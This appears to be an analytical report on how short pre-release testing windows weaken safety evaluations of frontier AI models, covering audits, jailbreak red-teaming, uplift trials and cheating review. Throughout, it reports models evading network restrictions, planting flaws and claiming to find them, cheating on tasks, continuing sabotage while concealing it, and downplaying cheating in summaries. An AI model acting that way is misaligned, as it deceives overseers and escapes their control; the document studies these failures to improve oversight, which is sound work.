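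To measure how often Mythos Preview misbehaved during training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had another model summarise them and flag worrying ones. Once staff were using Mythos Preview, software searched records of their work for misbehaviour by the model. The table applies the formula to some of the resulting rates, using 2,300 trials because Anthropic's full automated audit, which was separate from the 24-hour check, had 2,300 sessions.

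| Behaviour of Mythos Preview | Rate | Chance of at least one case in 2,300 trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access to its computer when blocked (training) | 0.2% | 99% | 1,500 |
| Trying to get around network restrictions (training) | 0.05% | 68% | 6,000 |
| Succeeding in getting around them (training) | 0.01% | 21% | 30,000 |
| Trying to bypass restrictions (internal use) | below 0.01% | below 21% | over 30,000 |
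| Clear dishonesty (internal use) | below 0.0002% | below 0.5% | over 1.5 million |

The clear cases of dishonesty came from earlier versions of the model. When staff asked these versions to find security flaws in a program, the models occasionally inserted a flaw and reported it as one they had found. At the highest rate consistent with Anthropic's figure, testers would need about 650 audits of 2,300 trials each to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

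Such a rare behaviour can still matter, because users prompt a model far more often than testers do. If a model gives ten million responses a day, a behaviour that occurs in 0.0002% of them occurs 20 times a day.

A model also takes longer to test as its behaviour improves. If a new version misbehaves half as often, testers need twice as many trials to have the same chance of seeing the misbehaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless or destructive actions unusually rarely, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic than with less capable models. A short test was therefore more likely to miss these actions, and each one it missed could do more damage.

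### Why an audit is not a random sample

These calculations are only a rough guide to what Anthropic's audit could have found. The rates from internal use are upper limits, and they apply to single responses, whereas one audit session can contain dozens of conversations. If an average session had 100 responses, 2,300 sessions would contain 230,000. Testers would then almost certainly see a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of responses, but they would still have only a 37% chance of seeing one that occurs in 0.0002%.

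Auditors also look for situations likely to produce bad behaviour. In each session, an investigator model sets up a simulated situation and probes the model being tested, and a judge model scores what happens. Anthropic started some of these sessions from real sessions in which a model had behaved badly. If such targeting makes a behaviour 50 times as common, raising its rate from 0.01% to 0.5%, testers need about 600 trials instead of 30,000.

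A more skilful investigator can make up for a shorter testing window. Anthropic ran the audit twice, once with Opus 4.6 as the investigator and once with Mythos Preview investigating itself. Mythos Preview was far more effective at drawing out worrying behaviour, although the choice of investigator did not change the overall comparison between models. When testers target their search, they look hardest where they have found problems before. Anthropic acknowledged that a new model that misbehaved just as badly, but in different situations, would therefore look safer than it was.

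An audit is also less likely to find bad behaviour if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. If it behaved perfectly whenever it was suspicious, only about 1,600 of the 2,300 sessions could reveal a problem, and the chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 0.01% of sessions would fall from 21% to 15%. Nobody knows how much its suspicion changed what it did.

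Additional trials also help less when they repeat the same scenarios. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions came from about 1,150 written scenarios, with two sessions for each. If a behaviour appears in only one kind of situation in a thousand, but always appears there, running each scenario a second time adds nothing. The 2,300 sessions then have a 68% chance of finding the behaviour, the same as 1,150 sessions would. With 2,300 different scenarios, the chance would be 90%.

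This effect can be large in practice. In Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, the model that solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts would have solved 88% if every attempt at every task had had the same independent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a similar pattern in GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results concern ability, but the same is probably true of misbehaviour, so testers with an extra day will usually learn more by trying new situations than by repeating old ones.

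Finally, a tester or a judge model has to notice the behaviour. If a judge model detects only 80% of cases, testers need 25% more trials to catch the same number. Anthropic's 24-hour team found that Mythos Preview's competence made its false claims about its own work harder to spot, though still detectable.

People can read only a small share of the test transcripts that software generates. For the full assessment, Anthropic produced tens or hundreds of thousands of transcripts, and experts inspected hundreds or thousands by hand. A person reading 2,000 random transcripts would have an 18% chance of finding something that appears in 0.01% of them. Reading 30,000 at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work for ten people.

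### Why the early days find the most

Testers usually look for many problems at once, and some are much easier to find than others. Software engineers have long used reliability growth curves to describe how the number of known faults rises during testing. One of the best known is the Goel-Okumoto model, which predicts that testers will have found *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)) faults by time *t*, where *a* is the number they would eventually find and *b* is the rate at which they find each remaining fault. If *a* is 20 and *b* is 0.3 a day, they find about 5 faults on the first day and have about one left after ten days.

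The model assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. When they are not, testers get a misleading picture from their own progress. Suppose a model has 30 problems: 10 common ones, each with a 50% chance of coming to light on any day of testing, 10 uncommon ones with a 5% chance, and 10 rare ones with a 0.5% chance. On average, testers will have found this many:

| Days of testing | Common | Uncommon | Rare | Total found |
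|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 17.4 |
| 60 | 10.0 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 22.1 |

Testers find more than five problems on the first day and about one a day over the next nine. After ten days, more than half of the problems remain, but testing seems nearly finished because testers have already found the common ones. A Goel-Okumoto curve drawn through the totals for days 5 and 10 would predict 15 problems in total, with only half a problem left to find, when between 15 and 16 actually remain.

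A final day with no new findings is therefore weak evidence that testing is complete. In this example, testers would find nothing new on the tenth day about 69% of the time. If only the 10 rare problems were left, they would find nothing on about 95% of days. Managers who release a model because "nothing new has come up since yesterday" would be relying on a result that is likely even when problems remain.

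The jEdit experiment shows the same pattern in real testing, though it added people instead of days. On average, each additional student found fewer new faults.

Testers may find problems faster as testing goes on, because they learn. They may spend a week finding nothing, build a better tool, and then find several problems in a day. According to the Financial Times, testers of OpenAI's GPT-4 found some of its concerning capabilities only after two months. Developers also fix problems and retrain the model during testing, which can introduce new problems. A team that receives a new checkpoint on day eight therefore has to repeat some of its earlier tests.

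The serious problems that remain after a short test will tend to be rare, since testers have probably already found the common ones. But a team with only a few days may well find the most serious problem, because rare problems are not necessarily the most serious.

### How much effort goes into searching for jailbreaks

Attackers further complicate the search for ways around a model's safeguards because they choose what to try and can keep trying. OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6, or about what 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips would provide in 29 days of continuous running. OpenAI called its safeguard testing more intensive than for any earlier release and planned to continue the automated searches after launch.

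This figure measures effort, so it is not enough by itself to judge how safe the model is. A discovery curve would also require knowing when testers found each jailbreak and how serious it was. It would be fairly reassuring if they found most of the jailbreaks in the first 100,000 hours and few in the remaining 600,000, but a steady rate through to the end would suggest that many were left. The curve is also harder to interpret because OpenAI fixes each reported jailbreak and tests again, so later searches run against a stronger system.

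A large automated search also did not remove the need for a smaller search by experts. UK AISI's specialists, helped by inside information, often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak, though OpenAI's automated search may have been better at finding other weaknesses.

The number of attempts an attacker makes also affects the result. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has only a 37% chance of blocking 100 in a row. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI reports the model's worst-case performance for different numbers of attempts. It expects the results to vary more when the number is high, because a single failure by the model or by the software that grades it can change the outcome. The test also leaves out safeguards that protect the public version, so it overstates how easily a real attacker would succeed.

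On 3 August 2026, 25 days after the release, OpenAI added another set of results to the GPT-5.6 system card. They show the average success rate of attacks by GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. A low average can look reassuring even when a persistent attacker is likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

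### Predicting how often a known problem will occur

Before release, testers can estimate how often a model will produce a problem they already know to look for. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write its own. Software then checked the new replies for content that OpenAI prohibits. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy.

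To check the method, OpenAI used it to simulate GPT-5.5 and compared the result with what GPT-5.5 had done. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically correspond to a true rate of about 8 or 12. Errors were larger for rarer kinds of content, mostly by about as much as chance would explain. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had already released the model it tested the simulation on. It could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much for a fair comparison.

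Errors are proportionally larger for rare content because a sample contains fewer cases of it. If testers expect to see *k* cases, the actual number typically varies by about √*k*. A sample of 100,000 replies would contain about 8.6 cases of harassment, give or take 2.9, an error of about a third. Reducing the error to 10% would take 100 cases, and therefore about 1.2 million replies. OpenAI can generate replies in parallel, so this kind of test depends more on computing power than on the days available.

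OpenAI also compared Sol with GPT-5.5 and found two statistically significant changes. Prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and prohibited responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be a false alarm, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold, under which one comparison in ten would look significant by chance, and did not adjust for making several comparisons.

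Such forecasts work only for problems that someone has already defined. For example, software built to detect harassment will not detect that a model has started to hide its mistakes. Replaying the last reply of a chat also cannot show what a model would do over hours of work on a computer, the kind of work in which Mythos Preview caused the most trouble.

### Why longer tasks mean fewer trials

METR's usual evaluation shows how much of a testing window goes to work other than running the model. The evaluation estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR first gets the model working, then tries different harnesses on a small set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in total.

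These runs take about a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because computers fail, some tasks need repairs, and several people review any run where the model may have cheated. Renting twice as many computers would shorten only a small part of this. A tester with one week, the length of several testing windows that developers have published, might have all the scores but not know which ones were valid.

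METR's tasks have also become too easy. The original ones mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to start building longer ones. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and had only guessed how long many of them would take people.

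With so little data at the top of the range, choices about the analysis affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected older models less. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Testers could not have solved this by running the same tasks for a few more days, because those tasks reveal little about the limits of a model that completes nearly all of them.

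Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. According to the second half of its title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update introduced tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

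Longer tasks make the tests more informative about current models, but fewer runs fit in a fixed testing period. METR says that models usually work several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model that works four times as fast needs half an hour for a task that takes a person two hours, and ten hours for one that takes a person a 40-hour week. In five days of continuous running, one machine can complete 240 of the short runs or 12 of the long ones. If a behaviour occurs in about 1.2% of runs, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in 240 runs. With 12 runs, it has to occur in about 22% of runs for testers to have the same chance.

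More machines can make up for much of this loss. A hundred of them would complete 1,200 long runs in the same five days. But they cannot speed up work in which each step depends on the last. An engineer who repairs a harness has to wait ten hours to confirm that a long task now works, so five days allow at most 12 such attempts, and fewer if some runs finish while the engineer is asleep.

Some evidence depends on the total number of responses rather than the number of runs. If a model has a small chance of doing something reckless with each response, one run of 1,000 responses is as likely to reveal it as 20 runs of 50. Having fewer runs loses the most evidence about questions that each run can answer only once, such as whether the model can finish the task, and about behaviour that depends on how a run began.

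Building long tasks also takes time. To measure how long people take on a week-long task, METR would have to pay several experts to spend a week on it. If three did so, the task would need about 120 hours of skilled work before any model attempted it. This is one reason testers with only a week have to rely on existing tests.

Open-ended tasks also take longer to score, because people often have to judge the answers instead of using software. In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged the results. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful. If that also holds for safety tests, testers who realize halfway through a short testing period that they need a new kind of test will still have to design it themselves.

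## Which safety tasks degrade most when compressed?

Uplift trials probably degrade the most when time is short, because beginners need weeks to learn laboratory work no matter how many staff run the trial. Alignment audits of agents that work for hours at a time probably come next, and automated benchmarks probably degrade the least. This order is an inference, since no one appears to have compared the results of the same safety task done under short and long deadlines. It is based on how long tasks took, what testers said they had no time for, and a few cases where someone later rechecked the work.

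### Why some tasks cannot be hurried

Some parts of a task have to happen one after another, while people can share out the rest. If the sequential part takes *s* days, the divisible part takes *w* person-days, and *k* people share it equally, then:

minimum time = *s* + *w*/*k*

Suppose an automated benchmark suite needs one day of sequential work and 20 person-days of work that can be divided among staff, such as checking tasks and grades. Suppose also that an uplift trial keeps its participants in the laboratory for 40 working days and needs 60 person-days of preparation, supervision and grading. In this illustration, extra staff could shorten most of the work on the benchmark suite, but they couldn't shorten the trial's 40 days in the laboratory.

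| Staff | Benchmark suite (working days) | Uplift trial (working days) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 100 |
| 5 | 5 | 52 |
| 10 | 3 | 46 |
| 20 | 2 | 43 |
| unlimited | 1 | 40 |

Five people can finish the benchmark suite in a working week, but adding staff can't shorten the trial to a week. Computer engineers use the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much extra processors will speed up a program. The formula overestimates the speedup from adding people, because new staff need training and larger teams spend more time coordinating. When the work is running a model, adding computers can help in the same way as adding staff, but a task that takes a model ten hours still takes ten hours on a hundred machines.

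How much a task degrades depends on more than its minimum time. A search for rare behaviour loses more than a search for common behaviour because it needs far more trials. A test that requires the final model cannot begin until developers stop changing the model, so evaluators may have only a few days to run it. For work that depends on expert judgement, *k* cannot exceed the number of experts available.

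Poor work also does more harm when nobody can see that it is poor. Managers who know that a test is unfinished can wait for it or add precautions. If the work only looks finished, it may falsely reassure them, just as a hurried radiologist who misses a tumour and reports a clean scan may reassure a patient.

### Automated benchmarks

Benchmarks suit a short deadline better than any other safety test. Once the test harness works, software can run hundreds of tasks at once, and staff can practice on an early checkpoint before repeating everything on the final model. In METR's experience, though, repairs and reviews take longer than the runs themselves.

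Checking is the task most vulnerable to haste. In June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it disclosed a bug in a test in which models try to make a small language model train faster. The score depended on training time, but the rented machines could have any of several processors, so a run's score could rise or fall depending on which one it got. The bug had affected the published scores of eight models, which changed by between −0.5% and +59% when Anthropic reran the test on a single type of processor.

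The bug could easily have distorted a safety judgement, because Anthropic watches for sudden jumps in how well its models do AI research. Mythos 5 achieved an average speed-up of 69.6 times, which is 14% higher than the 60.8 its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored on the same hardware. Compared with the published figure for Mythos Preview (42.4), the improvement looks like 64%.

This bug went unnoticed through several releases, so an extra week before one of them might not have exposed it. The rerun is good evidence that a benchmark can finish on time with a hidden fault, but it provides little evidence of how often haste is responsible.

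Benchmarks may also be quick to run but not very informative. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds on all but one of the tasks in Anthropic's suite for AI research, so the company no longer uses the suite to rule out dangerous ability. Even if evaluators finish such a suite in three days, they still need slower tests to determine whether the model has that ability.

### Elicitation

Elicitation is mostly trial and error. A tester watches a model fail, works out why, changes the prompt or tools, and runs it again. Several people can try different approaches at once, but the attempts within each approach have to happen in order.

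The gains from elicitation vary widely. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well on a test of writing very fast low-level code when it used an experimental harness instead of the standard one. But a prompt telling the same model to use its tools heavily and write its own tests raised its SWE-bench Verified score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. A team that skips elicitation may therefore miss almost nothing or half of what a model can do, and it has to do the elicitation to find out which.

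In the rerun of the training test, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged a speed-up of 32.6 times, well below the 50.7 of the older Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one round of improvements and judged the result good enough. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best, so Anthropic concluded that it had the ability but used it less consistently. A hurried tester who looked only at the average could have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.8 lacked the ability.

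External evaluators have said they needed more time for this kind of work. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, a minimal set meant to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model did too well for METR to establish one. METR judged that the model probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues believe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot build a harness suited to the model.

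Extra days alone may not be enough to get the best scientific work out of a model. In Anthropic's experience, this takes scientific expertise, skill with language models, and often several rounds of refinement. More time will not make up for the lack of a biologist, for example. However, tools built for one model often help with the next, so a prepared team loses less in a short window. The evidence that elicitation changes results comes from measurements on a handful of tasks, while the evidence for the link to short windows is testimony.

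### Red-teaming of safeguards

Even a week of red-teaming by testers who have worked with the developer before is likely to produce something useful, because attackers can work in parallel and the first successful attack may come quickly. UK AISI often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. The private firms that tested the same model had worked with OpenAI over many launches, so they already knew its rules and could reuse earlier methods.

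A short search for jailbreaks provides much weaker evidence that few remain than a longer search does. Shortening the search therefore does the most damage when the safeguards are good, because the remaining weaknesses are harder to find.

Testers also need time to learn how dangerous a jailbreak is. Counting successful jailbreaks isn't enough, because some get past a safeguard but leave the model too confused to do skilled work. OpenAI therefore tested the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software vulnerabilities. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability.

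Red-teamers can practise on an earlier model, but they need the final safeguards to know whether an attack still works. The published evidence shows how much effort went into searching for attacks and what the search found. It doesn't compare short and long searches against the same safeguards, so it remains uncertain how much a shorter search would miss.

### Uplift trials

The best public record of how long an uplift trial takes comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. The participants tried to teach themselves five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received safety training but no instruction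 in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to request.

The laboratory phase ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Much of this time could not be compressed. To pass the cell culture task, for example, participants had to keep human cells healthy while moving them to fresh containers three times in a row. The cells needed time to grow between moves, and hiring more supervisors would not have shortened that time.

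The trial ran for eight weeks, but the whole project took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead the trial. The team had to design and pilot the tasks, obtain ethical approval and recruit participants. The paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was under way. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

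Even after eight weeks, the trial had only partly answered its main question. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With groups this size, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if at least 20% of the language-model group had finished. A shorter trial would have had even fewer completions.

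Participants with language models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. A two-week trial could measure such early steps, which might be better than no trial. But early progress did not lead more people to complete the core tasks, so a short trial could easily make a model look more helpful than it was.

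Moving the trial to a computer saves some time. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience typically completed one long task each, which could fit a short schedule if enough people were available. Ten others without scientific backgrounds took a series of written and multiple-choice tests, which still took two months. Neither group did laboratory work, so the results cannot show how well either would have performed in a laboratory.

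Developers run much smaller exercises before a release. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet, and had five teams of three people plan a biological attack on paper. The groups may be small because of cost, secrecy and a shortage of experts, as well as the schedule. Comparisons this small can detect only very large effects. If five of seven people with a model succeeded at a task and none of three without it did, a split that extreme would still occur by chance about 8% of the time.

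Small exercises can still provide useful evidence. In another of Anthropic's tests, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat all the specialist teams, and independent graders estimated that similar work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this its strongest sign that the model might replace rare expertise.

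But a good plan may fail in a laboratory, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could not check before launch whether the model's biological designs would work. When time is short, an uplift trial therefore tends to become a test of planning, which addresses a related but easier question. The chemists and the teams planning an attack also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic expected to be similar to the final one but did not compare directly.

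The evidence on duration is strong because the dates are on record and the biology sets a minimum time. It is much less certain how much a developer loses by substituting a smaller exercise.

### Alignment audits of long-running agents

An audit of an agent that works for hours has almost every feature that makes a safety task degrade when compressed. Each session is long, each step depends on the one before, and the worst behaviour may be rare. Someone has to judge whether a strange action was an accident, a shortcut or something worse. An audit that misses the problem also looks the same as an audit of a safe model. The 24-hour test of Mythos Preview had most of these weaknesses, and staff discovered the model's most worrying behaviour only by using it.

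Everyday use also revealed new behaviour in Mythos 5. In at least one case, Anthropic found that several copies of the model, working on mathematics problems on shared computers, used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their own work. An auditor who tested one copy at a time could not have seen this. To find it deliberately, someone would have had to think of the situation, set it up, and run it long enough for the copies to interfere with one another.

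When evaluators have many situations to cover, they check some only briefly. Anthropic expected no important change in Mythos 5's behavior if it worked for another AI developer or a government, but based this on "a few very lightweight assessments". The expectation may be correct, and the company had other reasons to consider the risk low. Still, a developer with more time could have built realistic versions of both settings.

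Long sessions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that UK AISI placed GPT-5.6 Sol in the middle of research tasks that an AI had already begun to sabotage. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of cases, and in 76% of those it discussed the sabotage in its private reasoning without telling the user. At that rate, testers would need about 2,500 sessions to collect 25 such cases, and they would have to read the model's reasoning as well as its final messages.

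Apollo Research found that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned in 16% of samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The model may have suspected tests less often, or revealed its suspicions less often. Testers would need a new experiment to distinguish these explanations, so running the same test for another week would not settle the question.

More computers let auditors run more sessions but help much less with designing situations or interpreting results. Auditing early checkpoints can help people prepare, though later training may change the behaviour they are looking for. There is moderate evidence that compression harms these audits, mainly from one well-documented failure, which had causes besides the time limit, and from evaluators' testimony.

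### Reading transcripts for cheating

A test score doesn't reliably measure a model's ability if the model cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal what the secret tests would check. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

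The estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model had cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

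The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its answers are the same. Discarding the suspicious runs left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of others mainly on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

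Hurried reading would raise such an estimate, because a reader who misses a cheat counts it as a success. For a dangerous ability, this error is on the cautious side, whereas hurried elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. But a missed cheat also makes the model look more honest than it is, so the same careless reading can overstate the risk from the model's abilities and understate the risk from its dishonesty.

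Models can make their work harder to check. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine learning tasks with impossibly high target scores, to see how it would behave when it had a reason to cheat. According to OpenAI, the model often called its strategy cheating in its reasoning, but played down or omitted the cheating when summarising its work for the user. A tester with a hundred runs to check before the evening might read only the summaries and miss it.

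Reading test runs is easy to divide between people. At half an hour each, 1,000 runs take 500 hours to read, which ten people could finish in a little over six working days. Software can reduce the load by picking out suspicious runs. But the readers have to understand the task well enough to recognise a forbidden shortcut, and they all have to apply the same standard, so the last disputed cases usually take longest.

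With more reading time, METR could have determined whether the model cheated in a particular run. To find out whether the model would have succeeded honestly, METR would need to repair the task and run it again.

A recheck of the biology trial shows how a mistake in reading records can go unnoticed even without a rush. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the step where participants chose pieces of DNA to join together. Of the 60 people with language models who requested materials, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. Participants' notebooks showed that 27 people, including the four already counted as wrong, had used an incorrect combination in their last attempt, and four more had used the wrong method.

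This left 29 people who could have succeeded at the laboratory step, and 12 of them (41%) did, compared with a success rate of 21% under the original count. Poor advice from the models therefore seems to have contributed more to the trial's disappointing result than the first analysis suggested, and poor manual skill less. Some of the people with the wrong pieces might have failed even with the right ones.

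The recheck appeared in November 2026, more than 14 months after the trial ended. The original team had half a year to analyse its data, so haste is not an obvious reason it missed this. But if careful researchers can miss this in that time, testers with a few days are likely to miss similar things. The evidence that reading records closely can change a result is strong, but the evidence about how much worse hurried readers do is only indirect.

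### Fixing a fault and retesting

Testers must find a fault before engineers can reproduce it and change the system, and then testers must try again. Suppose finding and reproducing a jailbreak takes two working days, blocking it takes two, and retesting takes one. A team with twenty working days can complete four rounds, but a team with five can complete only one and has no time to respond if the retest fails. Extra engineers can repair several known faults at once, but they can't start on faults that retesting hasn't revealed yet.

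GPT-5.6 shows why several rounds of testing matter. With the initial safeguards on, the jailbreak that OpenAI tested on CyberGym let the model solve 10.0% of the tasks, which fell to 0% after further changes. But UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its own testing and expected more testing to find similar ones. If the work had stopped after the first repair, OpenAI would have known that it had blocked one attack, but not how easily testers could find another.

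A repair can also make the system worse in a different way. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of harmless questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5, but gave safe responses to 94.3% of the most severe requests, down from 95.8%. These changes came from training the new model rather than from a last-minute repair, but they show why a retest should include harmless requests and old attacks as well as the attack that prompted the change.

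Developers sometimes respond to a deadline by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic did this when it launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with new software to detect dangerous requests. The company said it had prioritized catching as many of these requests as possible so that it could launch sooner, and would make the detection more precise later. This is unusually direct evidence of how a schedule affected a safeguard. The software would block some harmless requests, and complaints from affected users would make the problem visible.

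Retesting requires the repaired system, so nobody can do it in advance. Managers can respond to a known fault by delaying the release or switching off the affected feature. A fault that has been repaired but not properly retested is more dangerous, because people may assume it is fixed. There is good evidence that several rounds of testing are useful, but it comes from a few launches in which testing continued for weeks.

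### Writing and challenging the safety argument

The last task is to explain why the evidence supports a release. This means connecting the test results, the safeguards and the ways the model could cause harm, and stating how much risk remains. The resulting safety argument depends on every other task, so it loses time whenever an earlier one overruns, much as testing does in a software project.

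The review process for Claude Opus 4.6 had several steps that could not overlap much. Specialist teams at Anthropic wrote a report on the model's abilities, and a separate team criticised the weaknesses in its argument. The specialist teams then issued a final version, the critics responded again, and the chief executive and another senior leader made the decision. Critics can prepare questions in advance, but they cannot challenge an argument until it is written.

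Judgement has become more important because simple arguments that a model is safe are running out. Anthropic could rule out a dangerous level of research ability in models that scored below certain benchmark thresholds, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached them. The company instead relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long tasks and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could fully replace a junior researcher. A critic with plenty of time could ask those employees what would have changed their minds, but one with only an afternoon could do little more than check that the report described the survey accurately.

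Anthropic has released models before publishing its full argument about their risks. It published a promised report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. With Mythos 5, the company said its conclusion about novel biological and chemical weapons was much less clear than for earlier models, and left a fuller discussion of the remaining risk to a forthcoming report. Its rules do not require a complete risk report for every model, and staff may have discussed these questions thoroughly before launch. But outsiders could not challenge the full argument before the company decided to release the models.

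Extra staff help only a little with safety arguments, because an argument must be coherent and few people understand all of its parts. The loss in quality is also very hard to see, because the final report doesn't show which objections a critic would have thought of with more time. The evidence for this task is the weakest of the eight, consisting of descriptions of the process and a few publication dates. Nobody has compared hurried safety arguments with unhurried ones.

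### A ranking

The table ranks the tasks by how much useful information each would probably lose if a team of ten qualified people had five working days instead of twenty. The order is an inference from the evidence above, and adjacent tasks would probably lose similar amounts.

| Rank | Task | Main limit on speed | Likely result of a short window | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uplift trials | people have to learn and cells have to grow | visibly unfinished, or replaced by a smaller exercise | strong on duration |
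| 2 | Alignment audits of long-running agents | long sessions, rare behaviour, new situations to build | finished with hidden loss | moderate |
| 3 | Fixing a fault and retesting | each round waits for the one before | known faults visible, failed repairs hidden | moderate |
| 4 | Elicitation | trial and error | finished with hidden loss | moderate |
| 5 | Writing and challenging the safety argument | waits for other results, few qualified critics | finished with hidden loss | weak |
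| 6 | Reading transcripts for cheating | number of skilled readers | finished with hidden loss | strong that it matters, weak on haste |
| 7 | Red-teaming of safeguards | number of attackers, late changes to safeguards | common weaknesses found, rarer ones missed | moderate |
| 8 | Automated benchmarks | setting up and checking | mostly finished, with some hidden faults | moderate |

Some of these rankings depend heavily on the size of the team. Reading transcripts ranks sixth only because ten people can share it. Two people would need about 31 working days to read the same 1,000 runs, which would move the task close to the top. Elicitation would rank lower for a team that already had a good harness from an earlier model.

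The best argument against the ranking is that it puts the wrong task first, because a missing trial may do less harm than a finished audit that overlooked something. It is obvious when an eight-week trial has not happened, so a developer can plan around the gap. For example, Anthropic could not be sure whether Mythos 5 would give serious help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to make known biological or chemical weapons, so it assumed the model would and applied stronger safeguards. A compressed alignment audit, by contrast, produces a report that looks complete, and managers may relax precautions because of it.

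This view is stronger if developers can reuse a trial. METR notes that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward once participants are in place. If the results held for a year or two, a developer would lose little by skipping a new trial for a particular release. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back in 2025, so an old trial may become unreliable just as models become more useful to beginners.

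The objection is right about deciding which finished results to distrust, even if uplift trials lose the most information. A manager making that decision should set the missing trial aside and scrutinize the alignment audit most, followed by repairs that nobody has retested and low scores from models that nobody has had time to elicit properly.

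## What reduces the damage done by short deadlines?

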